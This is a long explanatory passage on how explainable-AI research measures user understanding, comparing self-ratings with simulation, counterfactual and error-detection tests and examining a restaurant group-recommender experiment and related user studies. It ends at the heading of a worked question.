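# Measuring whether users understand AI explanations: why different objective tests give different results

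## What it means to test a user's understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. In this field, a model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimate of the risk of default. Some models are easy to run but hard to understand. The rule that connects their inputs to their outputs was fitted to past examples by a training procedure rather than written by a person, and the result may be a hundred decision trees voting together or a neural network with millions of numerical weights.

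An explanation is information that a user receives about why or how a model produces its outputs. It can be a sentence, a chart, a list of rules, or a few similar past cases. The most common kind in research is the feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (an applicant's income, a word in a review, a pixel in an image) for its influence on the output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, compute these scores for models too complex to read directly, and the user typically sees them as coloured shading over the input. Most attributions concern a single output, so a loan officer learns which features raised one applicant's predicted risk and has to work out how the model behaves in general from a series of such cases.

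A test of understanding has to find out whether the officer manages that. Understanding here means the user's grasp, or mental model, of how the model works, and researchers measure it in two ways. Subjective understanding is how well users say they understand, usually on a rating scale. Objective understanding is what they can show on tasks that have correct answers. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with human participants. They counted 22 that measured subjective understanding, 25 that measured objective understanding, and only nine that measured both. Explanations generally raised the ratings, but their effect on task scores was mixed.

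### Why researchers do not just ask

Asking users how well they understand an AI system is easy, and many studies still rely on it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it higher when text by a language model accompanied the charts explaining the system's decisions. These ratings reflect how the explanations felt to participants, and would indicate what they had learned only if ratings and learning rose and fell together. There is a fair amount of evidence that they often don't.

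*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared how satisfied people were with explanations and how well they performed afterwards without help. Its 189 participants practised choosing the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, and a benefits calculator supplied the right answers. A third of the participants got no explanations. Another third got useful ones, for example that this person will live long, so filing later pays off through larger monthly payments. The rest got "placebic" explanations, which restate the answer as if it were a reason, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. Then everyone took a test without help. The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05, and the group with no explanations by 2.87. The two groups that received explanations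 were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them, so a researcher could not have used those satisfaction scores alone to tell which explanations were useful.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how wrong the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. A heatmap, in the style of a feature attribution, marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the AI's answer. Some participants saw the heatmap in the correct place, while others saw it shifted sideways. In the worst condition, where only 55% of the highlighted region was correct, participants correctly predicted the AI's answer 52.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with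 fully correct heatmaps. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the fully correct group, and mainly among participants who predicted well. The ratings were therefore least informative about the people whom the explanation had failed, which is where a researcher would most want to rely on them.

Some of this is probably not specific to AI. People think they know how things work until they have to explain them, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, summarizes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. In those experiments, participants rated how well they understood the way 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. The ratings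 dropped once people had tried to explain. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among non-technical users of SHAP explanations, first with 40 participants under observation and then with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders reading an AI's predictions of default risk, and their sense of understanding also shrank when the researchers examined it.

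Ratings are still useful. In the Social Security study, people who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). There is also no better way to find out whether an explanation is pleasant to read than to ask users. But a rating can't replace a test. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had the same users rate explanations and take prediction tests, and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped.

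Much current work collects both objective test results and users' own ratings. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) answered ten comprehension questions about two unfamiliar applicants, then rated how easy the explanations were to understand. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), which studies a model that predicts demand for bikes, uses three objective measures: how accurately people predict, whether they grasp the relationships the model has learned, and whether they can spot the regions where it goes wrong. The study measures these separately because a person can predict well from intuition about when people ride bikes, with little idea of what the model does.

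### Simulation as a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that researchers were judging whether a model was interpretable largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and described some alternatives. The most demanding is to have real experts do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formula to score the explanation, perhaps by how few features it uses. The option that matters most here falls between these two and has ordinary people do simplified tasks that keep the essence of the job.

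For that middle option they proposed two simulation tasks. In forward simulation, or model simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would output, even where the model is mistaken about the world. In counterfactual simulation the person also gets the output, and must say what change to the input would turn it into a different, specified one. (A further suggestion, having people choose the better of two explanations, measures preference.)

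Their list does not include error detection, in which the user judges whether an output is correct, as a separate task. But they name better identification of errors as one sign that an explanation works in a real application, and they classify an existing test, in which people must tell a model's true output from a corrupted one, as forward simulation. Later researchers made error detection a separate task.

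Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Rong and colleagues use "simulatability" for the extent to which participants succeed in doing so. Under both definitions, the evidence is a score that people achieve. That score depends on the model, the explanation and the group of readers, so it may change with different readers even if the model stays the same.

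Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that understanding is best thought of in terms of abilities, and prediction is one ability among several. In the line-graph experiment, 23 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the AI was using, 12 named the right one, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Prediction scores don't show whether the nine had learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule, or knew the rule but couldn't put it into words, which is plausible when the patterns are abstract squiggles.

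Any such test also differs from real use. Most authors now use "proxy tasks" for tasks that measure understanding without asking users to make the decision they would face in practice. (In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term only for evaluation without humans.) Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used much the same material for a proxy task and a decision task. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the proxy task, one group predicted the AI's verdict and scored 64% whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the decision task, another group received the verdict as advice and made the judgement themselves. When the advice was wrong, they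 still answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals, but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. They nevertheless trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, which is another reason to doubt ratings.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the tasks require different amounts of attention to the explanation. People who have to predict an AI's output must study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. If so, a proxy task such as prediction measures how well people can use an explanation when they have to, and a good score doesn't show that they will use it when it's optional.

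### Three restaurants and three rules

A small example makes the kinds of question easier to compare. Five friends want to have dinner together, and each has rated three restaurants from 1 to 5. A program takes the ratings as input and recommends one restaurant.

| Restaurant | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Friend 4 | Friend 5 | Total | Lowest rating | Ratings above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
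| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 | **3** | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 | **4** |

The system's recommendation depends on its rule. The additive rule picks the restaurant with the highest total, which is A with 19. The least-misery rule picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest, which is B, because nobody rated it below 3. The approval rule picks the restaurant with the most ratings above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, that is C, which has four. The setting and rules come from *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* by Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), who asked the same participants all three kinds of question.

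Suppose the program follows the additive rule, and the user has read one sentence explaining that the program recommended A because A has the highest total rating. We know the exact rule, so we also know the right answers to the test questions.

*Model simulation: what will the program recommend for these ratings?* A. The user has to add up three rows and compare the totals. (In a real test the ratings would be new ones, since this explanation gives the answer away.)

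In a counterfactual task, the user identifies a change to the ratings that would alter the recommendation. For example, Friend 5 could raise C's rating from 1 to 4, which would bring C's total to 20 and put it ahead of A. Raising the rating only to 2 would leave C at 18, still behind A. Other changes would also work, and a test might ask the user to name one or to choose from a few options.

*Error detection: the program recommends C. Is that correct?* No, because C has 17 points and A has 19. "Correct" here means consistent with the additive rule, which might well be wrong about whether the five would have a better evening at C.

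Knowing that the highest total wins is enough to answer all three questions, but the questions are not interchangeable, because a user with a false belief about the program can fail one and pass another. Suppose a user thinks that the program follows the least-misery rule. Asked what the program will recommend, this user incorrectly says B. Asked whether C is a correct recommendation, the same user correctly says no, but by applying a rule the program doesn't use.

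A difference between scores can also mean more than one thing. Imagine that one group of users gets the sentence as its explanation and another gets a chart. If both groups answer 80% of the simulation questions correctly and 50% of the counterfactual ones, the counterfactual questions were harder, but that difference doesn't show which explanation is better. Now imagine that the sentence group does better on simulation and the chart group does better on counterfactuals. The benefit of an explanation then depends on the task used to measure it, which is called a task-by-explanation interaction. A researcher who had set only one of the tasks would have reached the opposite conclusion from a researcher who had set only the other. Both situations can be described as "different tasks gave different scores", so when the three kinds of question give different results, researchers have to work out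 whether the difference comes from the explanation, the people who read it, or only the questions.

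## An experiment that gave the same people all three tests

Asking everyone all three kinds of question can keep differences between people from distorting the comparison. Waterschoot and colleagues did this with the restaurant recommender described above. They mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people understand how such a system combines a group's ratings. They compared the three kinds of question only afterwards, while trying to explain the spread in the scores.

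### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, and dropped 19 who failed attention checks. They randomly assigned the remaining 271 to nine groups of about 30. Each group saw recommendations from only one rule (additive, least-misery, or approval with a threshold of 3), with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the same sentence and a bar chart.

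Participants under the additive rule read that the restaurant had the highest total rating, and those under the approval rule read that it had the most ratings above 3. Both explanations state the whole rule. Participants under the least-misery rule read only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, so they still had to work out that the lowest rating decides. The chart showed every friend's ratings as bars and the quantity the rule uses as a line.

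The scenarios were bigger than the three-restaurant example. Five friends had rated ten restaurants and had already visited three of them, so the system chose from the other seven. In every group, four friends had similar tastes and one disagreed. Waterschoot and colleagues picked this arrangement because a group that agrees hardly needs an explanation, and because a lone dissenter can easily be treated unfairly. A dissenter can also lead the rules to choose different restaurants. One rating of 1 can rule out a restaurant that the other four friends like under the least-misery rule, but it removes only one of five votes under the approval rule.

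Participants first trained on six scenarios. In each one, they chose a restaurant, saw the system's choice (with the explanation, if their group got one), and then chose again. So even the people without explanations saw six worked examples of the rule, with all the ratings visible.

Participants then answered six test questions with new ratings, which the researchers modelled on a questionnaire that Wang and Yin (2021) used in *Are Explanations Helpful?* Two questions tested simulation, two were multiple-choice counterfactual questions, and the last two tested error detection, where "correct" meant consistent with the rule the participant had trained on. Each answer scored 1 or 0, and a participant's objective understanding was the average of the six scores.

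Participants also rated their own understanding before and after the six questions. Each time, they agreed or disagreed with two statements, one of which was "I can predict how the model will behave."

### The scores

Waterschoot and colleagues had preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and design in advance. They expected explanations to raise the scores, and the chart to raise them more than the sentence alone, but the scores did not differ significantly between the three explanation conditions (F = 1.49, p = .23). F compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, and p is how often chance alone would produce an F at least that large. The effect of the explanation also didn't vary significantly with the rule the system followed (F = 0.44, p = .78).

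The rule itself did affect scores (F = 4.08, p = .018). The p-value is below the researchers' threshold of .025, which they set lower than the usual .05 because they were running two such analyses. In follow-up comparisons, people under the least-misery rule scored higher than people under the approval rule. This is slightly odd, since the least-misery sentence was the vaguest of the three, but it makes more sense if people learned the rule mostly from the ratings and recommendations.

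Self-ratings also showed no significant effect of explanation and a clear effect of the rule (F = 6.35, p = .002), but this time the additive group was the one that scored higher than the approval group. The researchers advise designers who care about understanding to prefer the least-misery or additive rule to approval voting. Better test scores support the least-misery rule, while greater confidence supports the additive rule.

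The average test score was 0.72, but scores varied a lot between kinds of question. The table below gives the share of correct answers for each kind, with the mean time per question in brackets.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 (52 s) | 0.52 (113 s) | 0.82 (37 s) |
| Sentence | 0.81 (59 s) | 0.54 (114 s) | 0.91 (39 s) |
| Sentence and chart | 0.74 (48 s) | 0.53 (112 s) | 0.84 (40 s) |

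Scores varied little between conditions but a great deal between tests. Across all three conditions, participants got about 76% of the simulation questions right, 53% of the counterfactual ones and 86% of the error-detection ones.

The counterfactual questions also seem to have split people into those who could answer them and those who couldn't. A participant could only score 0, 0.5 or 1 on a pair of questions, so the mean and standard deviation determine how many people got each score. For the group without explanations, the standard deviation was 0.43. Together with the mean, this implies that nearly 40% got both questions right, about a third got neither, and only about a quarter got exactly one. If everyone had had a 50% chance on each question, half would have got exactly one. Part of the split may come from differences between the rules, since the published figures for each task combine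 all three.

### Why the explanations added so little

Waterschoot and colleagues reject the possibility that the test was too hard for an explanation to help. Scores were fairly high even without explanations, and participants spent longer on the study than expected, which suggests they had not given up.

They also doubt that the error-detection questions were too easy. Their main evidence is that participants rated their own understanding lower after the six questions than before. Chromik and colleagues saw the same kind of drop among people reading SHAP explanations. But this is weak evidence, because everyone had just faced two counterfactual questions, which people got wrong nearly half the time, and those alone could have lowered their confidence. The error-detection questions may still have been too easy, since the group without explanations got 82% correct, which left little room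 for improvement.

The researchers favor the interpretation that people settle for an understanding that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. On this account, participants got what they needed from the ratings and the earlier recommendations and then paid little attention to the explanation. The idea comes from *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), in which 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static visual explanations spent about a fifth as long on the work as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

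Explanations did harm in one experiment and had little effect in the other. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest this is because the more complex explanations in the earlier study were interactive and theirs were not. Interactivity can't fully account for the difference, because Kaur and colleagues found the loss of accuracy with static charts too. The time people spent may be a better clue. The practitioners seem to have used the charts as a shortcut, whereas the people in the restaurant study spent about as long on each test question with an explanation as without one. They may have ignored the explanations, or read them and found nothing new.

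I would not lean hard on satisficing here, because there is a plainer account.

Six worked examples with all the ratings shown give participants a lot of information, and anyone who has found the rule from them learns nothing more from a sentence stating it. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to know what participants looked at. Waterschoot and colleagues didn't ask participants this, but propose doing so in future work.

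The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, which on this test means a gap of roughly 15 percentage points between the best and worst explanation. The sentence group averaged about 75% over the six questions, and the group without explanations averaged about 69%. That six-point difference could be chance or a real gain that 271 people were too few to confirm.

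The setting also limits the result. The researchers note that they tested only groups with one dissenter, that they didn't measure how much participants knew about AI, and that people may care more about explanations when more is at stake than dinner at an unnamed restaurant. The rules were also much simpler than a neural network, which nobody could work out from six of its outputs the way a person can work out the additive rule from a few examples.

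### How much the gaps between tasks can bear

Waterschoot and colleagues offer two reasons for the gaps between the columns. First, a counterfactual question requires several simulations, because the participant has to apply each proposed change and work out the recommendation again. This fits the response times. A counterfactual question took a little over twice as long as a simulation question, and someone who tries four options in turn and stops at the first that works will check two or three on average. Second, error detection was a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", so a guesser would be right half the time, whereas the other questions had at least four options.

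The paper reports no significance test of the differences between tasks, but the gaps are too large to be explained by which 271 people took part. Based on the published standard deviations, the 23-point gap between simulation and counterfactual questions is more than six times its standard error, and the 10-point gap between simulation and error detection is more than three times its standard error.

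The number of questions is a bigger worry. Each participant answered only two of each kind, so one unusually awkward pair of counterfactual questions would be enough to lower the counterfactual scores. Fixing this would take more questions rather than more participants.

Another problem is that Waterschoot and colleagues gave everyone the simulation questions first, then the counterfactual ones, then error detection. In their guidelines for user studies, Rong and colleagues tell researchers to prevent order and learning effects when the same people go through several conditions, and the usual way is to vary the order. Practice may therefore partly explain why people scored higher on error detection than on simulation. Order can't easily explain the low counterfactual scores, because those questions came in the middle, and steady improvement or fatigue would have put the lowest scores first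 or last.

The times also need caution. The page with the first counterfactual question included an attention check, which must have added a few seconds but is unlikely to explain the extra minute per question. For simulation questions in the sentence group, the mean was 59 seconds and the standard deviation was 114, which suggests that a few people left the task for a while.

With those reservations, the experiment is decent evidence that these counterfactual questions were harder than the others. It is not evidence that the effect of the explanation varied with the task, because the researchers report no test of that. They tested for an interaction between the explanation and the rule, and didn't find one.

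In the table, the sentence group beat the group without explanations by 8 points on simulation and 9 on error detection, but by only 2 on counterfactual questions. That smaller gain is weak evidence of such an effect, because its standard error is about 6 points and the true gain could easily be as large as the other two.

The 9-point gain in error detection is harder to dismiss, since it is about 2.3 times its standard error. A researcher who had set only those two questions might well have reported that the sentence worked. But three tasks and three explanation conditions allow nine such comparisons, and it wouldn't be very surprising for the largest of nine to be this large by chance. The gain is worth testing again with more questions.

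Waterschoot and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure understanding with a variety of tasks and look at the results separately, because different tasks give different results. Their data support this when the goal is to describe how well people understand a system. A researcher who used only error detection would have reported 86% accuracy, and one who used only counterfactual questions would have reported 53%, for the same people and the same system. The data give much weaker support when the goal is to choose between explanations, because the ranking was the same on all three tasks, with the sentence first, the sentence with the chart second and no explanation last.

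## Model simulation: predicting what the model will output

In the restaurant experiment, people saw six worked examples and then predicted the program's recommendation for new ratings. Most simulation tests follow this format, but they differ in what people can see while they predict. If the explanation is still on the screen, people may score well just by reading it, whereas without it they need to have learned something about the model.

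### Training, testing and scoring

During training, participants see inputs and the model's outputs, usually with explanations. Researchers often ask participants to predict each output before revealing it, so that they have to think about it. At test, participants get new inputs and predict the outputs without seeing them. If the model classifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, the correct answer is "edible".

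When the outputs are categories, the score is the share of participants' predictions that match the model's outputs. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. They balanced the items between the network's two answers, so a participant who guessed or always gave the same answer would score about 50%. If the network had classified 80% of the mushrooms as edible, a participant could have scored 80% by always answering "edible".

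When the model outputs a number, participants can't be expected to match it exactly, so researchers measure how far each guess is from the model's prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used this measure with a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. Participants saw ten apartments in training and then guessed the model's price for new ones. If the model predicted $1.2 million and a participant guessed $1 million, the simulation error was $200,000. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see the weight on each feature. Errors were smallest among people who saw the two-feature model with its weights and largest among those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights.

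The distance between a user's prediction and the model's output has no fixed chance level, unlike the share of correct answers, and it depends on the scale of the outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as large, so a guess that was 20% too low was off by a tenth as many dollars. An error of $200,000 therefore means little unless we compare it with another group's error on the same apartments.

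### When the explanation gives the answer away

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original description, the participant sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that this makes the task trivial for many kinds of explanation. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the model's predicted probability. A participant who reads that a review is 93% likely to be positive can predict the output without knowing anything about the model.

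An explanation can still reveal the model's output after the probability is removed. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting how a model would label wines. Some of them saw feature attributions as coloured bars, with one colour for each label. These students all came to choose the label whose colour had more bar in total. One chose Label 1 because there was more blue. This method works well because the attributions roughly add up to the model's output, but students could use it equally well without reading the feature names.

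A larger experiment in the same paper suggests that many people depend on seeing the bars. The researchers fitted several possible strategies to the answers of 335 online participants, excluding those who seemed to be guessing. When participants could see the attributions during the test, adding up the bars fitted everyone's answers best. When they couldn't, it fitted best for only 32% to 65% of them, depending on the dataset, and the rest seemed to rely on a few features they remembered as important.

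Other explanations reveal less about the model's output. In *Rules or Weights?*, some participants saw a decision tree, which is a series of questions, such as whether the alcohol content is above 11, with a prediction at the end of each branch. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid which branch applied to each item, so participants had to trace it themselves. They correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's answers about mushrooms when they could see the tree and 63.9% from memory. The tree agreed with the network on only 90% of the items, so someone who traced it perfectly would have scored 90%. Participants who saw a list of weights did about as well from memory as with the list in front of them.

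I think both tree scores are valid. The 78.7% is more relevant if users will have the tree beside them at work, while the 63.9% is the evidence for any claim that the tree taught them how the network behaves. The same distinction applies to the apartment experiment. That model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, and participants who could see this number could calculate part of the prediction. Their small errors show that two weights are easier to apply than eight, but not how much they would have remembered the next day.

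### Hase and Bansal's four controls

Hase and Bansal designed a test to isolate how an explanation affects people's ability to predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified whether a film review was positive, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. No earlier study had combined the test's four controls.

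Participants studied 16 examples and then predicted outputs for different inputs, without looking back. Because the explained items and test items were separate, an explanation of one review couldn't directly reveal the model's output for another. But the test also measured memory, and some participants said they found it hard to retain what they had learned.

To measure a baseline, participants first studied the 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. If a participant goes from 70% to 75%, the effect is five percentage points, and the 70% is what the participant could achieve from the examples and general knowledge.

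Hase and Bansal write that any improvement can come only from the explanations. This claim is a bit too strong, because participants also got a second look at the examples and a second try at the questions. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much people improve from repetition alone.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) took its baseline earlier, before participants had seen any of the model's outputs. Participants first classified ten people as high or low earners, which measured their intuition about the subject. After a learning phase, they predicted the model's outputs for the same ten people. The difference between the two scores isn't a clean measure of learning, because the first round was scored against people's true incomes and the last round asked about the model. But the baseline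 showed no significant difference in intuition between participants who would choose their own questions about the model and those who would get the same information as a fixed report. A head start is therefore unlikely to explain why the first group did better at the end (p = .004).

**Researchers should balance the items by whether the model was right.** Suppose a model correctly judges 90 of 100 randomly chosen film reviews. A participant who reads well but knows nothing about the model gives the true answer every time. This matches the model's answer on the 90 reviews it got right, so the participant scores 90%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the participant understands the model very well.

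Now suppose the model was right on 50 of the reviews and wrong on the other 50. The same participant scores 50%, no better than guessing, while someone who knows how the model works still scores 100%. Hase and Bansal also balanced the two outputs, so that correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives each made up a quarter of the items. A participant who always answers "positive" then scores 50% too.

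For a model with two outputs, let *a* be the share of items on which the model is right, and *k* the participant's chance of knowing the true answer. A participant who always answers with what they believe to be true matches the model with probability

*ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

When *a* is one half, the formula gives one half whatever *k* is, so knowing the subject doesn't raise the score. The formula assumes that *k* is the same for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. This is often false, because a confusing review can fool both a person and a model. A participant who knows the true answer for 90% of the reviews the model got right, but only 60% of those it got wrong, would score 65% on a balanced test rather than 50%. This is one reason to measure a baseline as well.

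Balancing also makes the test less like ordinary use. Half of the items are the model's mistakes, so the score doesn't measure how often users would correctly predict the model's output in practice.

**Test scores better reflect how much an explanation helps when users must answer every item.** Some explanations apply to only a few inputs. Suppose a rule gives the model's output for only 10 of 100 items. If users can skip items, they can answer just those 10 and score 100%. If they must answer all 100, they get those 10 right and guess about half of the others correctly, for a score of about 55%.

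With these controls in place, few of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested showed a clear benefit.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in another way in their line-graph experiment. They generated each graph as a random wiggle of 200 points and added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The wiggle already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class.

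The heatmap could stay on the screen during the test because it showed where to look but not whether the answer was A or B. The graphs had no subject matter, so participants couldn't use prior knowledge to predict the AI's answers. The researchers couldn't have controlled for such knowledge by balancing correct and incorrect AI answers, because the simulated AI was always right.

In the shifted heatmaps, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region was over the true feature, and the heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, first on 20 training graphs followed by feedback and then on 20 test graphs without feedback. Chance level was 50%.

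| Heatmap overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. At 70% overlap, accuracy was already close to chance, so it could hardly fall further at 55%. Twenty coin flips would give a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the scores in those two groups look much like guessing.

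The 69% average for fully correct heatmaps combines participants who predicted very well with others who stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants, 28 scored below 80%, a level that someone guessing would reach less than 1% of the time. Baer and colleagues don't know why so many people failed to learn. A few seem to have focused too much on the heatmap itself. Across all four groups, when asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the shape of the line.

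The experiment lacked the group without heatmaps that Hase and Bansal would have wanted. It therefore shows that correct heatmaps were better than badly misplaced ones, but not whether the misplaced ones did harm or just failed to help.

These scores also slightly change how to interpret the lack of correlation between self-ratings and accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, the five ratings had correlations of .28 to .43 with accuracy. At 70% and 55% overlap the correlations were mostly near zero, but if nearly everyone is guessing, the differences in accuracy are mostly luck and no rating could correlate with them reliably. The 85% group is stronger evidence against the ratings, because some people there predicted well and others didn't, yet most of the correlations were already close to zero. The correlations of −.15 to .10 among the 28 lower scorers with correct heatmaps are weaker evidence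 than they seem, because splitting a group by its scores tends to shrink the correlations within each half.

### What a high score shows

A high score shows that a person can predict the model's outputs on items like those in the test, given the information shown, but not how they made those predictions. The student who compared blue bars with red ones had a reliable method that didn't require knowing how alcohol affects the model's output for a wine. Another student in the *CoAX* study looked only at whether the model gave more importance to "vinegar taint" or to alcohol, and ignored how much of either the wine contained.

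A stricter test removes the explanation before people predict the model's output. In the larger *CoAX* experiment, people who had trained with explanations generally still predicted better without them than people who had never had any. They had evidently learned something they could use without the explanations, although it may have been a few associations rather than the model's rule.

People can also know the rule and still predict badly. With 85% overlap, 17 of Baer and colleagues' participants named the right pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly. Some of the other nine may have mentioned "peaks" without understanding much. Others may have known that peaks and valleys decide the class but looked at the wrong one, because the heatmap was partly in the wrong place.

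Low scores are also ambiguous. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants edited texts during training and watched how the model's predictions and explanations changed. On new texts, they still predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. The researchers see this as strong evidence against the explanations, since their participants had more access to the model than those in earlier studies. The result is discouraging, but when everyone scores near chance, the task may also be too hard for a small gain in understanding to show in the scores.

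The score also depends on which items the test includes. The user who mistakes the additive restaurant program for a least-misery one will still predict the recommendation correctly when the same restaurant has both the highest total and the highest minimum rating. This user would score 100% on a test made up entirely of such cases. To catch the mistake, a researcher has to include ratings for which the two rules pick different restaurants, which means guessing in advance which wrong rules people are likely to believe.

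## Counterfactual tasks: saying what a change would do

When a model rejects someone's loan application, they usually want to know what to change to get it approved. Being able to predict the rejection doesn't tell them that. Counterfactual tasks test whether users can say how a model's output would differ if its input were different.

Researchers call several quite different tasks counterfactual. The user may have to predict the output for an altered input, say whether the output would change at all, or find an alteration that changes the output. In the last case, the user can either choose the alteration from a list or create it from scratch.

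| Task | What the user sees | What the user answers | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the new output | An input, its output and an altered input | The output for the altered input | 50% with two balanced outputs |
| Say whether the output changes | An input and one change to it | Yes or no | 50% if half the changes matter |
| Choose a change | An input, its output and a list of changes | The change that alters the output | 25% with four options |
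| Create a change | An input, its output and the output to aim for | An edited input | No fixed level |

Hase and Bansal showed participants a film review, its true label, the model's output and a reworded copy of the review, and asked them to predict the output for the copy. As in Hase and Bansal's other test, participants answered once without explanations and once with them, but this time the explanation of the original output was on the screen. In one pair, both versions contained the phrase "a funny moment or two", but the copy replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did.

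Half of the copies got the same output as the original, so a participant who always answered "same as before" would score about 50%.

Hase and Bansal asked for predictions rather than creative edits because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same format to test whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its answers to altered questions.

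Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through a model by hand and then answer a "what if" question. A participant might calculate the output for inputs of −85 and −17, then say what it would be if the −85 were −89. Participants could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in for new ones, which presumably encouraged them to work out what the change affected rather than start again. The results fitted the common belief that decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, are easier to follow than neural networks.

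A coarser task is to predict only the direction in which the AI's output would change. In *Explanation Navigator*, participants said whether the AI would predict a higher or lower score for an applicant if one feature increased and the others stayed the same. A person can get this right without knowing whether the increase is big enough to change a decision.

If a model has only two possible outputs and the user knows the original one, asking whether the output changes is the same as asking for the new output. The questions differ when there are more possible outputs, or when the user doesn't know the original one. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants read rules describing which foods or medicines suited a fictional alien in various circumstances. They saw a recommendation and said whether the alien's satisfaction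 with it would change if one circumstance changed. Nobody told them whether the alien was satisfied to begin with, so they had to check the recommendation against the rules twice.

Lage and colleagues also gave the same people simulation questions with the same logical structure. Across six experiments, with 367 participants in the analysis, counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, and the odds of a correct answer were about 30% to 80% lower. In one of the six, neither difference was clear after correction for multiple comparisons. Guessing can't explain the lower accuracy, because a guess was more likely to be right on the counterfactual questions, which had two possible answers, than on the simulation questions, which required participants to tick the right categories from a list.

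### A worked question

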